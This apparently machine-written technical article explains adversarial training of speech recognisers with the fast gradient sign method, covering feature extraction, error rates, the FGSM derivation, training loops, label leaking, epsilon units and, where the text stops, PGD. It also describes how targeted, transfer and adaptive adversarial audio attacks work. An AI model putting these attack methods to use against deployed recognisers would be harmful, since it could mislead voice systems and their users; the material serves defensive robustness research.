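# Adversarial training for speech recognition with fast gradient sign perturbations: how it works and its limits against unseen attacks

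## How speech recognisers work and how small perturbations mislead them

Modern speech recognisers are neural networks that learn to turn recorded speech into written words from recordings paired with transcripts. In adversarial training, each training step computes a small change to the input, chosen to make the current network do worse on it, and then trains the network on the changed input with the correct label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Google researchers published for image recognition in 2014, needs little computation to find such changes. Speech researchers have used it in training to lower error rates on noisy recordings and to make recognisers harder to attack.

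### From waveform to features

A digital recording is a list of amplitude measurements, called samples. Microphone speech commonly has 16,000 per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Some networks take the samples directly, but many use a more compact description, the log-mel spectrum. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how to compute it. A window 25 milliseconds long moves along the recording 10 milliseconds at a time, and the sound inside it at each stop is called a frame. A Fourier transform measures the frame's energy at each frequency. Filters then combine these energies into bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing does. The bands are spaced according to the mel scale, which converts a frequency of f hertz to 1127 × ln(1 + f/700) mels. On this scale, the range from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers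 about 1,000 mels, while 7,000 to 8,000 Hz covers only about 138. Finally, the program takes the logarithm of each band's energy, which makes the values less sensitive to how close the speaker's mouth is to the microphone.

With 80 bands, thirty seconds of speech shrinks from 480,000 samples to 3,000 frames of 80 values, called features. A perturbation, the change added to the original input, can be applied to either the samples or the features. Changing the samples produces an audio file that someone could send to a recogniser. Changing the features alters the network's input directly, but the new values may not correspond exactly to any real recording. This matters little when the aim is only better training data, but it is more important when the concern is attackers.

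### Three designs

All recognisers have to align audio frames with text. A spoken word lasts about 25 frames on average, and the transcript doesn't mark which frames belong to which letter. In *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) classify modern systems largely by how they handle alignment.

The hybrid system, the oldest design still used in the experiments, pairs a neural network with a hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model is a statistical model that treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each representing part of a speech sound, and allows for differences in speaking speed. For each frame, the network estimates how probable each state is. A search program then combines these estimates with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model to find the most likely words. Training needs each frame to be labelled with its correct state. These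 labels come from forced alignment, in which an earlier recogniser uses the correct transcript to work out the most probable state for each frame. *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) calls this arrangement rather complicated because training has to run in several stages.

*Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) used a hybrid system for its FGSM experiments. In one set-up, the network takes 11 neighbouring frames of 40 mel features each, 440 numbers in all, and assigns one of 2,025 state labels. This task is much like image classification, with a small fixed-size input and one right answer, which made it easy to carry a method over from images.

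Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) trains a network without frame labels. The network outputs one symbol per frame, either a letter or a special blank, and a fixed rule turns the string into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. The blank preserves double letters; without one between the two n's, "dinner" would become "diner". Many strings can produce the same transcript, so the transcript's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those strings. Dynamic programming makes this sum manageable despite the enormous number of strings. CTC also assumes that, given the audio, the symbol at each frame is independent of the symbols at the others. It therefore learns no language model and usually needs a separate one.

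In an attention-based encoder-decoder, an encoder network turns the features into a sequence of internal vectors, and a decoder network writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the decoder weighs all the encoder's vectors (the "attention") and uses the tokens it has already produced. OpenAI's Whisper is the best-known example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, using 80-band log-mel features. Whisper processes audio in 30-second chunks. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes how it keeps generating tokens until it produces one that marks the end. Because each token depends on those before it, a perturbation that changes one word can also change the words that follow.

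### Counting errors

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). A program lines up the output with a correct reference transcript and counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, give an example in which the speaker says "This is the human ASR output" and the system returns "Thus is the real ASR output". Two of the six words are wrong, so the WER is 33.3%. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example from a telephone call with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against a 13-word reference, which makes the WER 76.9%. Insertions can push the WER past 100%. If the speaker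 says "stop" and the system returns "stop at the", there are two errors against one reference word, so the WER is 200%.

WER gives every word the same weight and penalises harmless differences of style. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring cut WER by up to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk such as how a reference transcript splits contractions. WER figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the scoring rules match.

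A fall in WER can be absolute or relative. Drops from 20% to 15% and from 4% to 3% are both 25% relative, but the first is 5 percentage points absolute, or 50 fewer errors per thousand words, while the second is one point, or 10 fewer errors. Under attack, even a large absolute fall can leave the transcript useless, as when a defence lowers WER by 15 points, from 95% to 80%. A percent sign can stand for either kind of change. Joshi and colleagues, for instance, give their changes in percent but label them "absolute", so the figures are percentage points.

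### Loss, gradient and the first adversarial examples

WER changes only when a word in the output changes, so it is a poor guide for making small adjustments to a network. Training instead uses a loss, a single number that falls smoothly as the network assigns more probability to the correct answer. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.11 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Hybrid systems like that of Sun and colleagues average the loss over labelled frames, CTC computes it for the whole transcript, and encoder-decoders sum it over tokens.

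The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Ordinary training computes the slopes for the network's weights and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Carrying the same calculation back one step further gives slopes for the input values. An attacker can leave the weights alone and nudge the input in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM does this in one step, using only the sign of each slope.

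In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used the name adversarial examples for inputs that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model errs. They worked with images and looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choosing. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly. So the direction of a perturbation can matter far more than its size. Adversarial examples made for one network also misled other digit classifiers, with error rates ranging from 2% to 87%.

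Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced FGSM. If a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can raise every value with a positive weight by a small amount epsilon and lower every value with a negative weight by the same amount. This raises the total by epsilon times the average size of the weights times the number of input values. The total shift therefore grows with the length of the input, even though no value moves by more than epsilon. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. They argued that neural networks behave enough like this sum to share its weakness. At 16,000 samples a second, audio inputs are long enough for the argument to apply.

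Early attacks on speech systems either synthesised new sounds or could only steer the output toward phrases that sounded similar. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that restriction. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser, with full access to its weights. For each of 100 recordings they picked ten wrong transcripts at random and searched for a quiet perturbation that would produce each one exactly, letter for letter. They succeeded every time. On average the perturbation was 31 decibels below the recording, which puts its peak at about 3% of the recording's peak. (This figure compares the loudest single samples. The signal-to-noise ratio, which other studies use, compares average power, so the two are not interchangeable.)

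The attack took up to 5,000 optimisation steps and about an hour on one graphics card to produce a single example. Carlini and Wagner also tried a single FGSM step, which could make the transcript wrong but could not produce a chosen phrase. When they aimed for a chosen phrase, the loss fell at first and then levelled off well short of the target, which they attributed to the nonlinearity of the feature computation and of the recurrent network that follows it. Their examples also stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, so in that form the practical threat was to systems that accept audio files.

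### Kinds of attack

The phrase-by-phrase attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker wants a particular output. In Joshi and colleagues' scenario, the attacker wants the harmless sentence about ASR output to be transcribed as "Transfer $1000 from my account". An untargeted attack aims only to make the transcript wrong. If it changes most of the words, it denies people the use of the system, so Carlini and Wagner's view that such attacks are of little use to an adversary, because turning "sentence" into "sentense" achieves nothing, seems too dismissive. Joshi and colleagues score the attacked output against both what the speaker said and the attacker's phrase, and a defence can do well on one score and badly on the other. Successful disruption gives a high WER on the true transcript, while a low WER on the target phrase means the attacker got the words they wanted.

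Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and hopes it also works on the target, as some of the digit examples did. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner still listed transfer between speech recognisers as an open question.

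An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. If the defender puts a denoiser in front of the recogniser, for example, an attacker who computes gradients through the recogniser alone may find that the denoiser removes the perturbation. An adaptive attacker computes gradients through both. Joshi and colleagues found that their denoiser, used only as a pre-processing step, failed against adaptive attacks. Adversarial training adds no separate component, so gradients from the trained model already reflect the defence. An adaptive attacker would still want to know which perturbations the model had trained on, in order to pick others.

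### Two aims under one name

Sun and colleagues say they want acoustic models that are more robust to natural data, and they test on two collections of noisy speech. Jurafsky and Martin give error rates for good systems of roughly 1.4% on well-recorded audiobooks but 25.5% on dinner-party conversation picked up by distant microphones. Radford and colleagues use "robust" similarly, to mean that accuracy holds up on recordings unlike the training set, whereas Joshi and colleagues mean that the transcript survives a perturbation computed against the model. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, illustrate the danger of such attacks with a patient whose call for medical help reaches the system as a message that all is well.

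There is some reason to expect adversarial training to help with both ordinary noise and deliberate attacks. If tiny changes to the input can greatly change a model's output, ordinary noise may expose the same weaknesses, and Sun and colleagues say that FGSM reflects the current model's "blind spots". But street noise or a different microphone changes the features by large amounts and in patterns unrelated to the model's weights, whereas an attacker picks the most harmful direction available. A lower WER on noisy speech is therefore little evidence that a model resists attacks, and vice versa.

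The word "adversarial" has two other uses in speech research that are easily confused with this one. In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to identify a recording's condition, such as the microphone used, from the recogniser's internal features, and the recogniser is trained to prevent this while still getting the words right. This method doesn't perturb the input. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces artificial data and another learns to tell it from real data, and the two are trained against each other. FGSM training has no second network and computes the perturbation from the recogniser's own gradient. Sun and colleagues reserve "adversarial training" for the domain-based method and call their own work data augmentation with adversarial examples, while Joshi and colleagues use "adversarial training" for training on adversarial examples, which is the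 usual meaning in work on attacks.

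## How the training works: the gradient-sign step, epsilon and the training loop

FGSM approximately solves a small optimisation problem. A network with fixed weights receives an input x, a list of n numbers that may be features or waveform samples, and L(x) is its loss on that input given the correct label. The problem is to find the perturbation δ that raises the loss most when added to x, without changing any single number by more than epsilon (ε). There is no formula for the exact answer in a deep network, so FGSM solves the problem for a linear approximation of the loss.

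### Deriving the step

Close to x, the loss changes almost in proportion to each small change in the input. If g₁ to gₙ are the slopes of the loss for the n input values, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The right-hand side is easy to maximise, because each δᵢ appears in one term only and its limit doesn't depend on the others. Where the slope gᵢ is positive, the best choice is the largest increase allowed, +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Where it is exactly zero, the value stays as it was. In short,

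δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ).

Goodfellow and colleagues published this formula. One backward pass through the network, the calculation that ordinary training already uses, gives all n slopes.

With this δ, every term gᵢδᵢ becomes ε times the absolute value of gᵢ. The approximation therefore predicts that the loss will rise by ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient. (A norm is a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers.)

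FGSM limits the change to each value separately, so it uses only the sign of each slope, and a value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) solves the same linear problem under other limits. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of δ, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so the steepest values move most. If it applies to the sum of the absolute changes, only the single steepest value moves, by the full amount allowed. The only perturbations in FGSM training are the equal-sized ones, but an attacker can use any of the three kinds.

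Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that long inputs are especially vulnerable needs a correction for the size of a network's starting weights. Designers usually give a unit with n inputs starting weights of a typical size proportional to 1/√n. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, took this into account and found that the L1 norm of the gradient grows as √n instead of n. They proved this for a wide class of untrained feedforward networks. In their image experiments the trend persisted after training, although strong regularisation (discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely) weakened it.

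### A worked example

For example, a classifier might have three features with weights (2, −1, 0.5). It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score s, and gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the input is (1.0, 0.5, −0.4) and the correct class is positive, the score is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, the probability is 0.79, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹·³) = 0.241.

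At this point the loss falls at a rate of 0.214 per unit increase in the score. Multiplying −0.214 by the weights gives the slopes for the three features: −0.428, 0.214 and −0.107. With ε = 0.3, FGSM lowers the first and third features and raises the second, which produces (0.7, 0.8, −0.7). The new score is 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.25. The probability of the correct class drops to 0.56 and the loss rises to 0.576.

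The L1 norm of the gradient is 0.750, so the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.225, to 0.466. The true rise is larger because the loss gets steeper as the score falls. Still, no other perturbation within ±0.3 raises this classifier's loss more, since its score is linear in the features and the loss always rises as the score falls. In a deep network, the slopes can change sign along the step, so a single step may miss the perturbation that raises the loss most.

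Random signs raise the loss much less than FGSM does. There are eight ways to move three features by 0.3 up or down, and the average loss over all eight is 0.281, a rise of 0.040, compared with a rise of 0.335 for the FGSM pattern. With 440 features there are 2⁴⁴⁰ patterns, so random draws will practically never hit the worst one. In image recognition, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with random changes of ±ε to every pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for a classifier trained on FGSM examples.

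### Training as a penalty on sensitivity

Training the network on x + δ instead of x minimises, to a first approximation, L(x) plus ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. The extra term shrinks only when the loss becomes less sensitive to the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that averaging the original and adversarial losses has the same effect, with a weight of ε/2. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) made the corresponding calculation for speech recognisers, whose loss covers a whole transcript.

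A programmer could also add the penalty to the loss directly, but would then have to differentiate the gradient with respect to the weights. FGSM training avoids this by treating δ as a fixed change to the data.

The resemblance holds only for small ε, and even in the simplest case adversarial training differs from an ordinary penalty on the weights. For the three-feature classifier, the worst perturbation always subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the correct class's score, here 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this subtraction happens inside the loss. If the original score were 6 instead of 1.3, losing 1.05 would raise the loss by only about 0.005. The pressure on the weights therefore fades for examples that the model classifies with a wide margin, whereas a separate weight penalty would still shrink them. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned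 that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that can't yet fit its training data.

Lyu and colleagues objected that the L1 norm doesn't treat all directions in the input alike. They thought this was unnatural and possibly harmful for data that preprocessing has made roughly Gaussian. Speech pipelines often normalise features in a similar way, but Lyu and colleagues tested only images.

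The penalty acts on the slope of the loss at the training inputs. Street noise moves features much further than ε, so a lower error rate in noise doesn't follow from the derivation. It could come from general regularisation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, proposed this explanation for conflicting results in image recognition. Adversarial training had improved ordinary accuracy on small datasets, where overfitting was the main problem, but it lowered their accuracy by slightly under one percentage point on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs that is hard to fit even with a large network. If the same explanation holds for speech, the benefit for ordinary speech should shrink as the training set grows.

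### The training loop

Sun and colleagues presented their procedure in 2018 as a nine-line algorithm. Its inputs are a training set of features with frame labels from forced alignment, a learning rate μ that controls the size of each weight change, and ε, which they call the adversarial weight.

1. Line 1 sets the initial weights.
2. Line 2 opens a loop that runs until the model stops improving.
3. Line 3 reads a mini-batch, a small group of M inputs with their labels.
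4. Line 4 averages the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights over the mini-batch and moves the weights by μ times that average, in the direction that lowers the loss. This is an ordinary training step.
5. Line 5 computes the gradient of each input's loss with respect to its features and multiplies the signs by ε.
6. Line 6 adds these perturbations to the inputs.
7. Line 7 pairs the perturbed inputs with the original labels to make a second mini-batch.
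8. Line 8 updates the weights again, using the second mini-batch.
9. Line 9 closes the loop.

The program doesn't store the perturbations. Line 5 computes a new one each time a recording is reused, whereas an ordinary augmented dataset, such as one with recorded street noise mixed in, stays the same as the model trains.

Keeping the original labels assumes that changing each feature by ε does not change the speech sound. This is reasonable for small ε. If ε were large enough to make one vowel resemble another, line 8 would train the network on incorrect labels.

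Running the loop once on the three-feature classifier, with a learning rate of 0.1, shows the effect of the penalty. The sum of the absolute weights starts at 3.5. The ordinary update in line 4 raises the sum slightly, to 3.502, because it mostly increases the first weight, which is already large. The update on the perturbed input then lowers the sum to 3.468. After both updates, the score on the original input has risen from 1.3 to 1.39, and the score under the worst perturbation from 0.25 to 0.35. Two ordinary updates would have raised the sum to 3.504 and the worst-case score to only 0.31.

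Goodfellow and colleagues organised the training differently. They defined one combined loss,

α × L(x) + (1 − α) × L(x + δ),

and updated the weights once per mini-batch on the sum. They set α to 0.5 as a first guess, found that it worked well and didn't explore other values. Under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, Sun and colleagues' two updates have nearly the same effect as one update of twice the size on this equal-weight average. The main difference is that line 8 starts from weights that line 4 has already moved. In practice Sun and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, so the match is looser than the pseudocode suggests.

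For some networks, how examples are grouped into mini-batches also matters. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, rescales internal values using averages over the current mini-batch. When Kurakin and colleagues used it on ImageNet, they found it important to put original and perturbed images in the same mini-batch. They replaced 16 of every 32 images with adversarial versions and gave each of those a weight of 0.3 in the loss. Sun and colleagues keep the two kinds in separate mini-batches, but they don't list batch normalisation among the layers of their network.

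#### Computing cost

As printed, the algorithm needs three forward and backward passes per mini-batch, where ordinary training needs one. The first pass is for the first update, the second is for the perturbation (since line 5 comes after the weights have changed) and the third is for the second update. In their prose description, Sun and colleagues instead compute the perturbation in the same step that trains on the original inputs. That would need only two passes, because a backward pass that has reached the first layer can also produce the gradients for the features with almost no extra computation. Lyu and colleagues likewise estimated that computing the perturbation roughly doubles training time.

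Stronger attacks take more computation because they need a new gradient for every step. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) used ten-step PGD to train networks that identify who is talking, and reported that more steps would have required too much computation. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which takes an hour per recording, is too slow for a training loop.

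Starting with ordinary training and adding the perturbations later can save time. Kurakin and colleagues tried delays of 10,000 to 40,000 updates out of about 150,000. The delays hardly changed accuracy on unperturbed images, but the longer ones reduced accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%. They settled on 10,000. Sun and colleagues' algorithm perturbs from the first mini-batch, when the weights are still close to random and the "worst" direction is not very informative.

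### Losses that cover a whole transcript

FGSM needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, so it can also be applied to CTC and attention-based recognisers, whose losses cover a whole transcript instead of single frames. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2019) applied it to attention-based recognisers for Mandarin in *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition*. They sum the loss over all the tokens of the transcript and take the sign of the gradient of that sum.

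Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020, *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*) worked with a recogniser in which one encoder feeds both a CTC output and an attention decoder. (Researchers also call this design hybrid, although it has no hidden Markov model.) For the CTC output, they applied FGSM to the CTC loss. For the attention decoder, they doubted that summing the loss over every token was the best choice. A disturbance concentrated on a few tokens may cause errors in much of the decoder's later output, and they suspected that the sum would dilute this local effect.

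Kürzinger and colleagues' "static window" therefore sums the loss over only a short run of tokens. They tried it on a synthetic recording of the sentence "Anie gave Christina a present and it was beautiful", with a window of three tokens. The recogniser returned "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful". Five of the nine words are wrong, though the recogniser had already written "any" for the name before the perturbation. The damage was local, and the last four words were still correct. They also found that the effect depended strongly on where in the sentence they put the window.

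The "moving window" method avoids having to choose a single position by sliding a window along the transcript. It computes a gradient at each position, divides each gradient by its own L1 norm and adds up the results before taking the sign. The division keeps a few windows with very steep gradients from determining every sign. The method is slower than plain FGSM because each position needs its own backward pass. With the window used in training, which covers four tokens and moves two at a time, a 20-token sentence needs about ten passes, while plain FGSM needs one.

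To combine the two parts of the recogniser, they add a weighted mix of the perturbations to the features:

x + (1 − ξ) × δ(attention) + ξ × δ(CTC),

with ξ (the Greek letter xi) between 0 and 1. At ξ = 0.5 this formula has a side effect that they don't discuss. Each perturbation is +ε or −ε at every feature. Where the two agree, the feature moves by the full ε, but where they disagree they cancel and the feature doesn't move at all. The mixed perturbation is therefore smaller overall than either of its parts, which may help explain why it did less harm in their trials. On a synthetic "Peter Piper" tongue-twister, the moving window alone caused a character error rate (the same calculation as WER, with letters in place of words) of 54.3%, CTC alone 41.3% and the mix 34.8%. These are single sentences, so the ranking is only suggestive. Adding the two gradients first and taking the sign afterwards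 would have used the full allowance at nearly every feature.

Their training schedule also uses far fewer adversarial mini-batches than Sun and colleagues'. The network trains normally for five passes through the data. During the next five, each mini-batch has a 5% chance of getting an adversarial counterpart, whose loss is added to the ordinary one. Over the whole run, that makes about one adversarial mini-batch for every 40 ordinary ones, compared with one for every ordinary mini-batch in the 2018 algorithm, so a result from one schedule is weak evidence about the other.

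### Label leaking

FGSM needs a label to compute the loss, and using the correct one can cause a problem that Kurakin and colleagues discovered on ImageNet and called label leaking. After training on FGSM examples, their network classified FGSM-perturbed images more accurately than the unperturbed originals. The perturbation depends on the correct label, and a single sign step is simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise it.

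In the three-feature classifier, the perturbation leaks the correct class. FGSM adds (−0.3, +0.3, −0.3) to the input if the class is positive and (+0.3, −0.3, +0.3) if it is negative, so anyone who could detect which pattern was present would know the answer without looking at the original features. A linear classifier is too simple to exploit this, but a deep network may be able to.

To prevent the leak, Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the perturbation from the label the network predicts, so that the pattern carries only the network's guess. In their experiments, the leak disappeared with this change, and also when they used several small steps instead of one. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, a 2017 study also of image recognition, found the effect even when the true labels played no part in generating the examples. It attributes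 the effect to one-step training, which naturally reshapes the loss until a small step along the gradient can lower it. Using predicted labels therefore removes one cause of the leak but may not eliminate it.

Kürzinger and colleagues followed the advice. They transcribe the recording with the current network, compute the perturbation from that transcript, and use the true transcript only for the weight update. The 2018 algorithm uses the alignment labels for both purposes, so leaking is possible there. Leaking couldn't have inflated Sun and colleagues' results, because they tested on noisy speech without adversarial perturbations. At worst, it made the adversarial mini-batches too easy and wasted some of the training. But when resistance to attack is tested using FGSM with true labels, leaking makes the defence look better than it is.

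When Kurakin and colleagues trained with one fixed ε, the network resisted only perturbations of that size, so they recommend drawing a new ε at random for each example. Kürzinger and colleagues draw ε uniformly from 0 to 0.3, with an average of 0.15. Sun and colleagues keep ε constant throughout training.

### What epsilon measures

Epsilon has the same unit as the input it changes. In one of their experiments, Sun and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.3 on speech features, while Jati and colleagues used 0.002 on waveform samples on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the units differ, we can't compare these two values to determine which perturbation is stronger.

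#### On a waveform

A waveform epsilon converts easily into a signal-to-noise ratio. FGSM moves practically every sample by exactly ε, so the power of the perturbation is ε². The level of a recording is usually given as its root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, the square root of its average power. It follows that

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(RMS / ε) decibels.

For a recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.002, the ratio is 50 and the SNR is 34 dB. The table applies the formula to three values of ε that Jati and colleagues tested.

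| RMS amplitude of the recording | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (quiet) | 32 dB | 20 dB | 12 dB |
| 0.063 | 42 dB | 30 dB | 22 dB |
| 0.1 (louder) | 46 dB | 34 dB | 26 dB |

Jati and colleagues measured a mean SNR of about 30 dB at ε = 0.002, which matches the middle row. At the same ε, the SNR is 14 dB lower in the quiet recording than in the louder one. The perturbation also stands out more in the pauses of any recording, where no speech covers it. For PGD, the formula gives the minimum SNR, because a multi-step attack can change some samples by less than ε.

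Nafez and colleagues instead set a minimum SNR of 27 dB and calculate ε for each recording by dividing its RMS amplitude by 22.4. This gives an ε of 0.0009 for the quiet recording and 0.0045 for the louder one. Unlike a fixed ε, this method applies the same SNR limit to recordings of different loudness.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified a small ε by the precision of the data. A digital image often has only 256 brightness levels, and a classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than one level. Speech experiments exceed that bound. In 16-bit audio, one level is about 0.00003 on the ±1 scale, so ε = 0.002 is about 66 levels. The precision argument doesn't cover a perturbation that large, so whether it is harmless to a listener has to be judged by what people can hear.

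#### On features

For log-mel features, the meaning of ε depends on how the features were scaled before they reached the network. If they are plain natural logarithms of band energy, adding 0.3 multiplies the energy in that band by e⁰·³, or 1.35, a change of 1.3 dB. Many systems, however, first rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so an ε of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation in some band were 2 logarithmic units, the energy there would change by a factor of 1.82, or 2.6 dB, and the factor would differ in bands with other standard deviations.

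It is unclear which of these applies to Sun and colleagues' experiments. They don't say whether they normalised their features, only that they followed the standard recipes of Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit. That doesn't settle the matter, because Kaldi's *Feature extraction* page describes mean subtraction as optional and leaves per-speaker normalisation of mean and variance to the scripts that users run.

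Sun and colleagues' ε is even harder to interpret for CHiME-4, one of their two collections of noisy speech, because there they used fMLLR features, which adapt the input to each speaker. According to Kaldi's documentation of feature transforms, fMLLR multiplies each list of features by a matrix and adds a constant offset, so each resulting number can mix several of the original features and no longer stands for the energy in one frequency band. The values of ε they tuned, 0.3 for Aurora-4 and 0.1 for CHiME-4, are therefore in different units, and the smaller value does not mean that CHiME-4 needed a perturbation one third as strong. Kürzinger and colleagues' upper limit of 0.3 is physically equivalent to the Aurora-4 value only if both teams scaled their features the same way.

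### Perturbed features and real sounds

An attack on the waveform requires the gradient of the loss with respect to each audio sample. Jati and colleagues obtained it by building the log-mel computation into the network as a fixed, differentiable first stage. The backward pass runs through the rest of the network, then through the logarithm, the mel filters and the Fourier transform, and gives a gradient for each sample. They perturbed the waveform rather than the features because this is closer to what an attacker could do in practice, and they noted that most earlier attacks on speaker recognition had perturbed only the features.

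Both Sun and colleagues and Kürzinger and colleagues perturb features, which are difficult to turn back into sound. Computing log-mel features discards the phase of the sound (where each wave is in its cycle) and merges neighbouring frequencies into one band, so the features don't determine a unique waveform. Kürzinger and colleagues say this loss of information is why the perturbed features can't be converted back to audio. Neighbouring frames also overlap. A 25-millisecond frame shares 15 milliseconds of sound with the next one, so their features can't vary independently. FGSM doesn't account for this when setting each sign, so it may produce a combination of features that no sound would have.

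The mismatch is probably worse in the 2018 frame-labelling set-up, although this is an inference from the algorithm and Sun and colleagues do not report it. Their network takes 11 neighbouring frames at a time, so each frame appears in up to 11 inputs, at a different position in each. Each input has its own label and gradient. FGSM may therefore raise a feature by 0.3 when its frame is in the centre of one input and lower the same feature by 0.3 when the frame is at the edge of another. No single sequence of features can contain both changes, so no recording can correspond to the full set of perturbed inputs.

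Some attacks turn altered features into sound. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes one that perturbs the internal features of a self-supervised speech model (one trained on recordings without transcripts), then uses a neural vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from features, to produce audio. The features of that audio may not exactly match the ones the attacker intended.

Training on perturbed features leaves a gap in the defence against waveform attacks, because a quiet waveform perturbation can push some features far outside the range the network trained on while hardly changing others. As a rough example, suppose the features are plain natural logarithms of energy, training changes each by at most 0.3, and an attacker adds a waveform perturbation 30 dB below the speech. In a band where the speech is at full strength, the perturbation can change the log energy by only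 about 0.06. In a pause where the background is 40 dB below the speech, the perturbation has ten times the background's power. It raises the energy there about 11-fold and the log energy by about 2.4, which is eight times the training limit.

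## Why resisting a one-step attack may not mean resisting stronger ones

An attacker can get around FGSM training by changing features by more than the training limit, ε. A network that withstands the FGSM perturbation of size ε can also fail against a different perturbation of the same size or smaller. Most of the evidence for this second weakness comes from image recognition.

### The min-max objective

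Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one formula. With θ for the network's weights and y for the correct label, training should find

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the average runs over the data and no single value of δ may exceed ε in size. The allowed perturbations form a box around x. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which FGSM solves approximately. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation. If the inner maximum is small for some input, no perturbation in the box can do much harm, however the attacker searches for it.

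In practice, training has to estimate the inner maximum by running an attack, and the estimate is too low if the attack misses the worst perturbation. FGSM training uses the loss at the FGSM perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that this is guaranteed to be the true maximum if the loss is linear in the box, meaning that its gradient is the same everywhere there. The guarantee also holds under the weaker condition that no slope changes sign inside the box, which is why FGSM was exact for the three-feature classifier even though its loss was curved. Deep networks are not guaranteed to meet either condition. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that image networks were considerably less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions, which is evidence against Goodfellow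 and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD searches the box more carefully:

1. Start with δ at zero or at a random point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α × sign(gradient) to δ, where the step size α is usually well below ε.
4. Clip δ to the box, so that any value above ε becomes ε and any value below −ε becomes −ε.
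5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

PGD computes a new gradient at every step, so it can change direction as it goes. An attacker can also run it from several random starting points and keep the most harmful result.

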